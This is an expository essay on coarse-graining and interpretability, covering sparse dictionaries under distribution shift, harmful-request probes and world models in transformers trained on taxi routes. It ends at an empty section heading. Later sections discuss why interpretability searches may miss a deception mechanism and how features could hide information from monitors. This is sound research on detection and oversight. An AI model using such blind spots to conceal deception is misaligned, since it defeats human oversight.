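Polymers are long chains of repeated chemical units. Schmid (2022), in *Understanding and modeling polymers*, notes that once a chain is long enough, its large-scale shape no longer depends on the details of its units. Physicists explain such results by repeatedly coarse-graining the system, which merges small parts into larger ones, and rescaling it, which changes the units of measurement so that the new system can be compared with the old one.

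A simple version treats the polymer as a chain of independent random steps along a line, ignoring collisions between distant parts of the chain. Suppose each step has a variance of 1. We coarse-grain by replacing each pair of steps with their sum, which has a variance of 2, and then divide by √2 to bring the variance back to 1. The table shows how this affects other properties of the steps.

| Property of the steps | After one round | After ten rounds (1,024 original steps) |
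|---|---|---|
| Average | multiplied by √2 | multiplied by 32 |
| Variance | unchanged | unchanged |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | divided by √2 | divided by 32 |
| Excess kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) | divided by 2 | divided by 1,024 |

If the average is zero, the steps approach a normal distribution, which further rounds leave unchanged. Physicists call such an endpoint a fixed point. Quantities that shrink near it are called irrelevant, those that grow are called relevant, and those that stay the same are called marginal. Chains with very different steps end up at the same fixed point, so the same description applies to all of them.

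This is a reason to expect some descriptions to survive a distribution shift. If the new steps differ from the old ones only in skewness, long chains will look the same as before. If the average instead moves from zero to 0.01, the change is almost invisible in a single step but grows to about ten standard deviations after 20 rounds. A quantity's size at the detailed level therefore does not determine its relevance.

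Irrelevant details can still matter for rare events. If each step of a chain is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the chance that all 1,024 steps are +1 is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The normal approximation gives about 10⁻²²⁴. It is excellent for typical chains but too high by a factor of about 10⁸⁴ for this one. Showing that the details are irrelevant on average may therefore not be enough to rule out a rare failure.

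### When averaging leaves no local rule

Physicists usually assume that a coarse-grained system obeys the same kind of law as the original, with different parameter values. This assumption can fail even when they do the averaging exactly.

The Ising model is a grid of spins, each pointing up or down, whose energy is lower when neighbors agree. One way to coarse-grain it is to keep every second spin in each direction and sum over the others, using the same formula as for beads. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, proved that on an infinite grid of two or more dimensions, at low temperature and without a magnetic field, no reasonable energy function describes the remaining spins. By their definition, a reasonable energy function can include interactions over any distance and among any number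 of spins, provided that their strengths add up to a finite total.

The trouble arises because the hidden spins can carry information between distant kept spins, even when every kept spin in between is fixed. If the kept spins alternate between up and down, their influences on the hidden spins cancel. The hidden spins can then line up with one another, mostly up or mostly down, and kept spins far away can determine which. The hidden spins in turn affect a kept spin in the middle of the grid. Eliminating spins can therefore leave a link to distant places, much as eliminating a slow variable from a climate model's equations can leave a memory of the distant past.

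An infinite alternating pattern has zero probability, but the proof requires only a large patch of it, which has a small positive probability. Van Enter and colleagues found the same failure when they averaged over blocks of spins, a method most physicists had considered well-behaved. At high temperature, however, the coarse-grained energy function exists and changes smoothly. Whether a simple description exists can therefore depend on the conditions as well as the choice of variables.

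### A proposal for neural networks

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalization to interpret neural networks. Their main goal is separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing a chosen coarse behavior. Ideally, a theorem would guarantee that once the coarse description is fixed, no disturbance confined to the discarded directions can change that behavior by more than ε. Such a bound would protect against a variable like b in the a + 2b network.

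The method would start with a list of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a behavior to predict, and a tolerable prediction error. It would return a shorter list of features, ranked by relevance to the behavior, and a bound on how much everything else could affect that behavior.

No such method exists yet. In future work, Greenspan and colleagues plan to build a toy model that shows renormalization in a network and a general tool for real models. They expect rigorous separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they think a probabilistic bound is more attainable than a strict one.

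The proposal also depends on a conjecture that trained networks have a natural scale. In physics, this scale is usually distance. In image generators that work by removing noise, the noise level is a plausible substitute, because increasing noise hides fine textures before it hides overall shapes. Language models have several candidates, including the length of text over which a feature stays the same, and these need not agree. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that networks may lack the fixed points that make the distinction between relevant and irrelevant sharpest in physics. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behavior.

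They suggest that a network's low-variance directions may be details that it treats as irrelevant. Experiments on language models mostly suggest otherwise. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), GPT-2's output, averaged over many tokens, is about equally sensitive to all 768 dimensions of its activations, which leaves "no safe directions to discard". *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that every model tested, including one with seven billion parameters, needed 70–90% of its dimensions to stay within 5% of its normal performance.

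Relevance can also change with further training. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied the weakest components of transformers' weight matrices. These can look unimportant before a model is fine-tuned for a task, but removing them after fine-tuning significantly harms its performance. Because developers also fine-tune models to make them safer, Staats and colleagues suggest that removing these components could damage a model's alignment, although they infer this from other tasks.

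Some ordering other than variance might still separate the details that matter from those that don't, but someone would have to find it and prove the bound.

### Fifteen numbers for a network in training

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact result for a narrower problem, predicting how a small network changes during training. It begins with a network that has two weights, a and w, and the output u = aw. Training moves u towards a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but under the same training rule the output starts rising at a rate of 2 from the first pair and 4.25 from the second. The output alone is therefore not a closed description, because its current value does not determine how fast it will change.

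Adding the variable K = a² + w² solves the problem, because the equations of training become

du/dt = −K(u − 2)
dK/dt = −4u(u − 2),

which contain only u and K. But this description has two variables for a network with two weights, so it is closed without being any simpler.

Wang and colleagues prove that a set of summary variables is closed exactly when any two networks with the same summary values also have the same rates of change in those values. They apply this to a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, trained on three inputs. They group the neurons by which inputs activate them and keep five averages for each group. With three groups, this gives 15 numbers, which reproduced the network's outputs to within about 10⁻¹³ over a short stretch of training.

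The description is exact only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs. It also covers only those inputs, and networks with the same 15 numbers can behave differently on others. Wang and colleagues prove that, for certain networks of this type, any smooth, exact description that determines the output for every possible input needs at least two-thirds as many variables as the network has parameters. Such a network with 720 parameters would need at least 480 variables.

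The comparison between 15 and 480 shows that a description can be tiny if it only has to be exact on the inputs used to build it, but must be nearly as large as the network to be exact on all inputs. The theorem does not settle whether a small description could be approximately right on all of them.

### Systems without shortcuts

A system is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its future state is to run it step by step. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, argues that advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. If so, studying a model's circuits would be an unreliable way to predict its behavior in new situations. The essay allows that coarse models may still make robust predictions, but only about a limited range of questions. For example, a simple evolutionary argument predicts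 that most species will have equal numbers of males and females, but doesn't explain most of their other traits.

The argument rests on an analogy with biology rather than a proof about neural networks. In a reply to the essay, a reader named Erik points out that safety often depends on coarse questions. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

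Israeli and Goldenfeld give exact examples in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied 256 cellular automata, each a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. The researchers looked for ways to group the cells into blocks and give each block a simpler value, so that the blocks followed a fixed rule of their own from every starting pattern. They succeeded for 240 of the 256.

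Rule 146, for instance, produces seemingly random patterns. If we divide the row into blocks of three cells and label a block 1 only when all its cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule in which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbors are 1. This description tracks how large solid regions shrink and ignores everything else. The ignored details affect individual cells, sometimes without limit in space and time, but they never affect the block labels. Because this holds for every starting pattern, the description remains accurate under any shift in those patterns.

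Rule 110 is a harder case because it can carry out any computation, and it is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. The simplest description they found predicts only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first step. They call this prediction trivial, but many safety claims require a guarantee that a particular pattern will never occur.

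They don't know whether the remaining 16 automata lack a coarse description or whether a larger search would find one. They could test each candidate exactly because a block's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors, which leaves 512 cases to check for blocks of three cells. There is no comparably short list of cases for testing a coarse description of a language model.

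## Sparse dictionaries on unfamiliar text

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions of cellular automata by grouping neighboring cells into blocks. Language models have no such obvious grouping, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to find better variables. This second network produces a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions that ideally each represent something a person would recognize.

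A sparse dictionary depends on the text used to train it and can miss much of what the model represents on other text. Classifiers built on its features have often done worse on new inputs than classifiers built on the model's raw activations.

### Features plus an error

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder reads an activation h and computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary, with nearly all the strengths equal to zero. The decoder holds one direction per feature. Adding up the directions w1, ..., wk, each multiplied by its strength, approximates the activation:

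h = z1·w1 + z2·w2 + ... + zk·wk + constant + error.

A transcoder uses the same formula, but its encoder takes the input to one of the model's MLP blocks (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and its decoder approximates the block's output. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a single activation.

Many researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, an idea called superposition. They therefore give the dictionary far more features than dimensions. A dictionary for GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, may have 24,576 features. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, but researchers may still be able to tell the features apart if only a few are active at once.

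Training reduces the average squared error over a large sample of activations while keeping most strengths at zero. Omitting a direction that rarely appears in the sample adds little to that average, so the dictionary may never include it.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, then counted the features of one that had a close match in the other. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 29% of features matched when the autoencoders were trained on text generated by the model itself, but only 13% matched when they were trained on a collection of instructions unlike anything in Pythia's training data. In other models, features usually matched slightly more often with ordinary web text than with the model's own text. The choice of text seems to matter most when the text is very different from what the model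 was trained on.

### How a shift turns the active directions

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of what goes wrong on new text. It begins with the second-moment matrix,

M = average of hhᵀ.

For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared size of the activations along v. The top r eigenvectors of M are the r perpendicular directions with the largest averages. Lim and colleagues call their span the active subspace, and similarly summarize the dictionary by the r directions its features use most.

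The faithfulness gap Δ measures how far apart these two subspaces are on the new text. If Π is the matrix that projects activations onto a subspace, then

Δ = |Π(new) − Π(dictionary)|,

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gap is zero when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

Suppose that the dictionary's subspace matches the active subspace on the old text. Lim and colleagues prove that

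Δ ≤ (2/γ) × |M(new) − M(old)|,

where the eigengap γ is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th largest eigenvalues of M(old). The old subspace holds more of the old activations' squared length than any other of its size, and a large eigengap means that a very different subspace would hold much less. The new subspace must in turn hold the most on the new text. Both can be true of very different subspaces only if M has changed a lot. When the eigengap is tiny, even a small shift can swap the last direction kept with the first one dropped.

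The second result concerns the squared length that new activations lose when we project them onto the dictionary's subspace. Some loss is unavoidable with r directions. The excess over the best possible choice satisfies

(γ'/2)Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ1 − λd)/2)Δ²,

where γ' is the eigengap of M(new), and λ1 and λd are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. The quantity Δ²/2 is the amount of the new active subspace that the dictionary misses. Since both subspaces have r dimensions, the dictionary covers an equal amount of less active directions instead. Each unit of that exchange costs at least γ' and at most λ1 − λd.

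For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, with an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 1 along the other. The dictionary keeps the first direction, and new text then rotates the whole pattern by 30 degrees. The gap is √2 × sin 30° ≈ 0.71. The matrix M changes by about 2.1, so the first bound is (2/3) × 2.1 ≈ 1.4, twice the true gap. The old direction now loses 1.75 units of squared length, while the best direction would lose 1, so the excess is 0.75. Because there are only two dimensions, both sides of the second result equal this excess, at (3/2) × 0.5 = 0.75.

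Lim and colleagues measured the gap with 64 directions in GPT-2 and in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows their GPT-2 results, converted to the average share of each active direction that lies inside the dictionary's subspace.

| Text | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Like the dictionary's training text | 73% | 26% |
| Web pages from after the model's training | 70% | 26% |
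| Financial filings | 25% | 6% |
| Prompts that invite made-up answers | 22% | 6% |

The transcoder fits the theory fairly well, since it covers most of the active subspace on familiar text and loses most of that coverage on the filings and the prompts. The autoencoder covers only a quarter of the active subspace even on familiar text, so the assumption behind the first bound fails. We can still bound its gap by adding its misalignment on familiar text, but that misalignment makes up most of the total. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's activations would overlap by about 8%, so on the filings the autoencoder's main directions are no better aligned than chance.

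### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues' remedy changes only the decoder, so the same features turn on with the same strengths as before. It first rotates the dictionary onto the active subspace of the new text, using the rotation that changes the features' directions least. It then adjusts the directions to reconstruct the new activations better, with a penalty for leaving that subspace. Both steps have exact solutions. On GPT-2, the adjustment took half a second and about 2,000 unlabeled activations, whereas retraining the dictionary took about 39 minutes and 100 million tokens.

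To test whether the features mattered to the model's output, the researchers deleted the 32 most important ones and measured how much the model's score for the target word fell, as a fraction of the fall after deleting every feature. For GPT-2's transcoder on the prompts that invite made-up answers, realignment raised this fraction from 0.74 to 0.96. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction changed the model's prediction error by 0.047 before realignment and 0.0014 after.

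The realigned dictionary was best or tied for best in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered two models, three shifts, two kinds of dictionary and three measures. Some of the comparisons were against dictionaries retrained on the new text. The gains were much smaller on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the fraction rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

The theorem bounds lost activation, not changed behavior, so it does not explain these gains. On the same GPT-2 prompts, rotating the dictionary without the second step reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero but made the description less faithful, lowering the fraction from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised the fraction to 0.85.

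One reason is that the active subspace contains only the largest directions, but GPT-2's predictions also depend on smaller ones. Another is that a dictionary also has features outside its main r directions, and its sparse reconstruction usually differs from the projection.

Lim and colleagues prove a bound on the change in prediction error, but the bound includes the difference between the projection and the reconstruction. It also assumes a Lipschitz bound on how the prediction error responds to errors in the activation, and such bounds can be very loose for transformers. For deleted features, they prove that the score cannot change much if the decoder hardly changes and the top features stay the same, but not that the score will improve.

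Realignment can also change what a feature means. On a prompt that should end in "American", the same three features suppressed nationality words before the adjustment and promoted them afterwards. The change looks like a repair, but anyone who had named the features by their old effects would need to check those names again. The method also requires a sample of the new text, and Lim and colleagues chose its settings separately for each shift, so it cannot prepare a dictionary for an unseen shift.

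### Do the features help on new inputs?

A dictionary could isolate the concepts that matter even if it reconstructs activations imperfectly. If it does, a classifier that uses a few of its features should not rely on accidental patterns in the training data and should stay accurate after a shift. An ordinary probe uses the raw activations, so it has many more inputs that could carry accidental patterns.

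Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They also simulated trying several methods on each task and keeping the one with the best validation score. Adding dictionary-based probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, even though these probes had the best validation score on 14 of the tasks.

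Eight tasks also used test inputs that differed from the training data. Three changed the language of the text, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logic. Overall, ordinary probes generalized better than dictionary-based ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The probes might rely on features that matched the answer only by accident, or the relevant features might not carry over to unfamiliar text. To test the first, they asked another language model to rank eight features by relevance in each of three tasks where the dictionary did badly. In a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", a feature for mentions of living rooms came first and one for scientific materials came last. The scores ran from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. Keeping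 only the top feature raised the score by 0.024 in this task and 0.052 in one other, which suggests that accidental features were part of the problem in some tasks.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a task more relevant to safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on requests that included four jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on requests from other sources with two new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

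Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single dictionary feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together fit the data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse after the shift. The dictionary had been trained on general text rather than conversations, so Smith and colleagues trained it further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

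The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstructions, and these too did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations. Some of the information about harmful intent must therefore have been in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the researchers' choice of features was not the only problem.

The dictionary did help the team find flaws in the training data. Its features revealed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws.

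Smith and colleagues made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results but kept the tool for exploring unexplained behavior. They don't know why the dictionary failed. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts rather than as a separate one, in which case the dictionary could be working as intended, though that wouldn't make it more useful for detecting harmful requests.

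### New combinations of old concepts

We don't know the true concepts in a real model, so it is hard to tell which part of a dictionary failed. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known concepts, with more concepts than dimensions. They left some combinations of concepts out of the training data. For instance, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A classifier for concept 1 could then do well in training by detecting concept 2, and fail when concept 1 appeared with concept 3.

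The autoencoders failed on the new combinations. Their encoders were an obvious suspect, because an encoder computes all the strengths in one quick pass and may learn which concepts usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches separately, for each activation y, for strengths z that minimize

½|y − Wz|² + λ(|z1| + ... + |zk|),

where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second favors solutions with few active features.

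With the true dictionary, this search let a classifier reach about 97% accuracy on new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. The search did little better than the original encoder when it used the autoencoder's dictionary. The failure therefore came mainly from the dictionary, because many of its directions were substantially wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the encoders performed poorly too. More training data did not solve the problem.

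An older dictionary-learning method, which alternates between the search and updating the directions, did better with up to 500 concepts. It reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for an ordinary probe. With 5,000 concepts, it too learned mostly wrong directions. Nobody has shown how to learn a good dictionary at the size a language model would need.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, classifiers built on the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for ordinary probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Those tests did not involve a distribution shift, because no public dataset of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts. The artificial activations also follow the superposition theory exactly, so the experiment shows what would go wrong if the theory were true but not whether the theory describes real models.

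These results give some support to Lim and colleagues' decision to repair the decoder rather than the encoder. But the artificial dictionaries were wrong from the start, and GPT-2's autoencoder may have been too. Realigning a dictionary with new text is unlikely to recover concepts it never learned.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

Anyone who runs the model can compute the dictionary's error on each input without labels. A large error means the features leave out much of the activation. In this respect the error resembles the residual of a reduced-order model, but no stability constant turns it into a bound on the model's output.

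Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used this error to decide when to trust a dictionary. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text, and steered it by amplifying each image's active features. If x is CLIP's representation of an image, b is roughly the average representation, and α sets the amount of steering, the result before rescaling is

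x + α(x − b) + α × reconstruction error.

The middle term exaggerates whatever makes the image distinctive. The last term carries the dictionary's error directly into the steered representation. Chatzoudis and colleagues divided the squared error by the squared distance of x from the average, so a ratio above 1 means the dictionary does worse than always guessing the average. When the ratio exceeded a threshold, they used CLIP's original representation instead of the steered one.

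One dictionary was trained on three image collections, and the threshold was set so that 90% of images from two of them would pass. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on four other collections.

| Images | No steering | Always steer | Steer if error is low | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0% |
| Scenes | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.80% | 0.1% |
| Everyday objects | 78.53% | 79.72% | 78.44% | 2% |
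| Satellite photographs | 31.61% | 30.76% | 30.39% | 54% |

The check prevented large losses on aircraft and scenes, but on everyday objects it blocked steering that would have helped. On satellite photographs, steering only the low-error images gave worse accuracy than steering all of them, so steering must have hurt the images that passed the check and slightly helped those that failed it. A dictionary trained on satellite photographs raised accuracy to 34.65%, so steering could work there with suitable features.

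Low reconstruction error and high explained variance can both mislead, because they measure the size of what the dictionary misses, not its importance. Kantamneni and Engels suggest in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

The dictionary can also reproduce an activation with the wrong features. Suppose it has one direction for chemistry and another for cooking, and the model represents requests about poisoning food halfway between them. Adding the two features in equal amounts reproduces the activation with zero error, but someone reading the features would see a question about chemistry and cooking. With 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, there are many ways to build the same activation, and preferring sparse solutions does not guarantee the right one. *Understanding AI from the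 Inside* makes the more general point that a dictionary may reconstruct an activation in a different way from how the model computed it.

An unusually large error is therefore good evidence that the dictionary does not cover an input, but a small error does not show that the dictionary's features have the right meaning or capture what the model will use.

### When a search finds nothing

Researchers may search a dictionary for features related to deception and find none. They can conclude that the network has no mechanism for deception only if such a mechanism would have appeared, on the text they examined, as a feature they would recognize.

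The harmful-intent experiment shows that the first condition can fail. A search for only a single feature would have missed information that an ordinary probe could extract from the raw activations.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. The contents of a dictionary also depend on chance. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, two autoencoders trained on the same text with different starting weights shared only about 10% of their features, so a feature missing from one dictionary might be present in another.

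A simple calculation shows how little an unsuccessful search may tell us. Suppose that before the search we think there is a 20% chance that the network has a deception mechanism, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If it would find a real mechanism 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If it would find one only 9% of the time, the chance falls to 18.5%. Nobody knows how often a real search for deception in a large language model would succeed, and the recovery rate on artificial data does not measure this.

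Recognizing the feature is also difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. A feature with a harmless-sounding description could still contribute to deception, and the team would not have examined it. Distribution shift makes this worse because a feature can stop tracking its concept on new text without any visible failure, and a monitor that relies on it would raise no alert.

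As a way around the problem, a reader in the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. With a dictionary, this would mean replacing each activation with its reconstruction and discarding the error.

Another participant objects that the reconstruction could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of the features, or in features that mean something slightly different from their labels. Discarding the reconstruction error would not remove this information, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's final representation with its reconstruction, accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on one collection of small images, though it fell much less on others.

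A successful search is easier to interpret than an unsuccessful one, because researchers can change the feature they found and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers who find nothing report exactly what they searched, for example that no deception circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. These scores estimate each component's influence on the output. Researchers also need to name the text they used to compute the scores, since a component that ranks low on familiar text may rank much higher on untested text.

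## Networks said to hold a map or a law of motion

A dictionary feature describes one small part of what a network represents. Some researchers make the much broader claim that a network trained to continue sequences has learned a model of the world that produced them. Such a world model represents the possible states of an environment and how each move changes them. This claim implies a prediction about behavior under distribution shift. If a network trained on taxi rides used a map of the streets to navigate, we would expect it to handle any route through the city, even one very unlike its training data.

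### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each ride lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the training data did not include the map. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and a third on random walks.

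All three networks assigned the highest probability to a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The first network also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. A probe trained on each network's activations identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of examples.

A network could pass both tests without a map. On a shortest route, the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far usually determine where the taxi is. The activations could therefore reveal the taxi's position even if the network did not track the moves, and this shortcut would stop working after a detour.

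Legal next moves are also weak evidence, because different states can allow the same ones. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa imagines a frog that moves along a row of lily pads, calling out "left", "right" or "stay". With five pads, all three calls are legal on pads 2, 3 and 4. A description that records only "first pad", "middle" or "last pad" therefore gives the right legal calls every time, but it is not closed, because "middle" doesn't determine where the frog will be after a jump to the left. A frog from pad 2 lands on the first pad, while a frog from pad 3 is still in the middle. Distinguishing pads 2 and 3 requires checking two calls in a row, because "left, left" is legal from pad 3 but not from pad 2.

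### Two routes to the same place

The frog's world is a finite automaton, with a limited number of states and fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. In the taxi's world, a state is the current intersection and the destination. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the automaton perfectly if its next moves are correct after every possible sequence. But almost perfect accuracy doesn't imply almost perfect recovery. For example, players might drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A network that ignores the earlier moves and always picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

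Vafa and colleagues base two stricter tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about automata. The theorem implies that if two states cannot be merged, at least one continuation (a sequence of moves) is legal from one state but not from the other. Two routes to the same state must have exactly the same legal continuations. The tests check whether a network fits these facts, counting a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

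- The compression test takes two routes to the same state and draws 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The network passes if it also accepts all 30 after the other route.
- The distinction test takes routes to two different states. Recall is the share of the shortest truly distinguishing continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real.

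They also tested the networks with detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the results as percentages.

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
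| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid rides, 1% detours | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid rides, 10% detours | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid rides, 50% detours | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Valid rides, 75% detours | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The next-turn scores are the same for all three networks, so they don't show how differently the networks respond to detours, but the new tests do. Training on efficient routes provided few examples of being off course, whereas random walks go almost everywhere.

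The random-walk network's compression score of 50% is harder to interpret. The network scored 100% when the continuations were one move long. The full test is very strict, because a single unlikely move in any of the 30 continuations counts as failure. If each continuation had 30 moves, and each move had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, a network would pass 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 41% of the time. The score also depends on the choice of threshold, a problem that *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tries to avoid with a test that doesn't need one.

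Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to two existing transformers that predict moves in the board game Othello, and one did pass. It was trained on artificially generated games and scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both distinction measures. When half its moves were replaced at random, 99% of its games were still valid. The other, trained on championship games, scored 0% on compression, and only 5% of its games were valid when 10% of its moves were replaced. As with the taxis, the network whose training data strayed from good play recovered more of the rules.

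### A good map, poorly used

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when the network made an impossible turn. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When the researchers instead drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true street map.

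But a driver with a perfect map who sometimes loses track of where they are will also make mistakes that don't look random. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk network and found a good map. They calculated an average activation for each intersection and used these averages to read the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time.

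They also showed that the network uses this information. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 200 trials, the network then made the correct move for the other intersection 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections.

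To test whether the network represents streets as well as places, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 77% of the streets and was among the top five for 93%.

The network made illegal moves because it sometimes confused one intersection with another. It packs the directions of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so they overlap. On familiar rides, the signal for the current intersection is strong enough for the overlap not to matter. The signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left. These states make up 0.1% of states on familiar rides but 5.4% on the rides used to draw the map. A different intersection's direction can then become the most active and make an impossible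 turn look legal. Beckmann and colleagues reproduced these errors by weakening the signal and adding noise at moments when the network had the taxi's position right.

The strength of the signal is therefore like b in the a + 2b network, because it hardly affects behavior until the inputs change. The network does have an accurate map, but anyone who relied on that description alone would have expected fewer failures under heavy detours.

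On this account, the compression score measures how reliably a network handles difficult rides as well as whether it treats equivalent routes alike. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came later, during long and unusual continuations. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the same starting routes lowered the score from 98% to 17%.

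Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the compression score from 52% to 69% and the share of rides that succeeded despite frequent detours from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so this repair solves only part of the problem.

Beckmann and colleagues found support for the original conclusion about the other two networks. They could read the position reliably at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17% in the one trained on routes with traffic. The earlier probe's score of over 90% was an average over examples, which can be high even if the probe does poorly at many intersections. The two groups also used different methods to read the position. Both networks represented the direction of the destination, which may be enough for an ordinary ride.

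Researchers have since changed the training to encourage better maps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a network trained this way on random walks represented streets better than one of the same size without the extra task (95% against 82%), but scored only slightly higher on compression (56% against 52%). *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves at once improves both compression and resistance to rare detours in networks trained on shortest routes. Neither method has yet produced a taxi network that does as well as the Othello network.

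### Orbits without gravity

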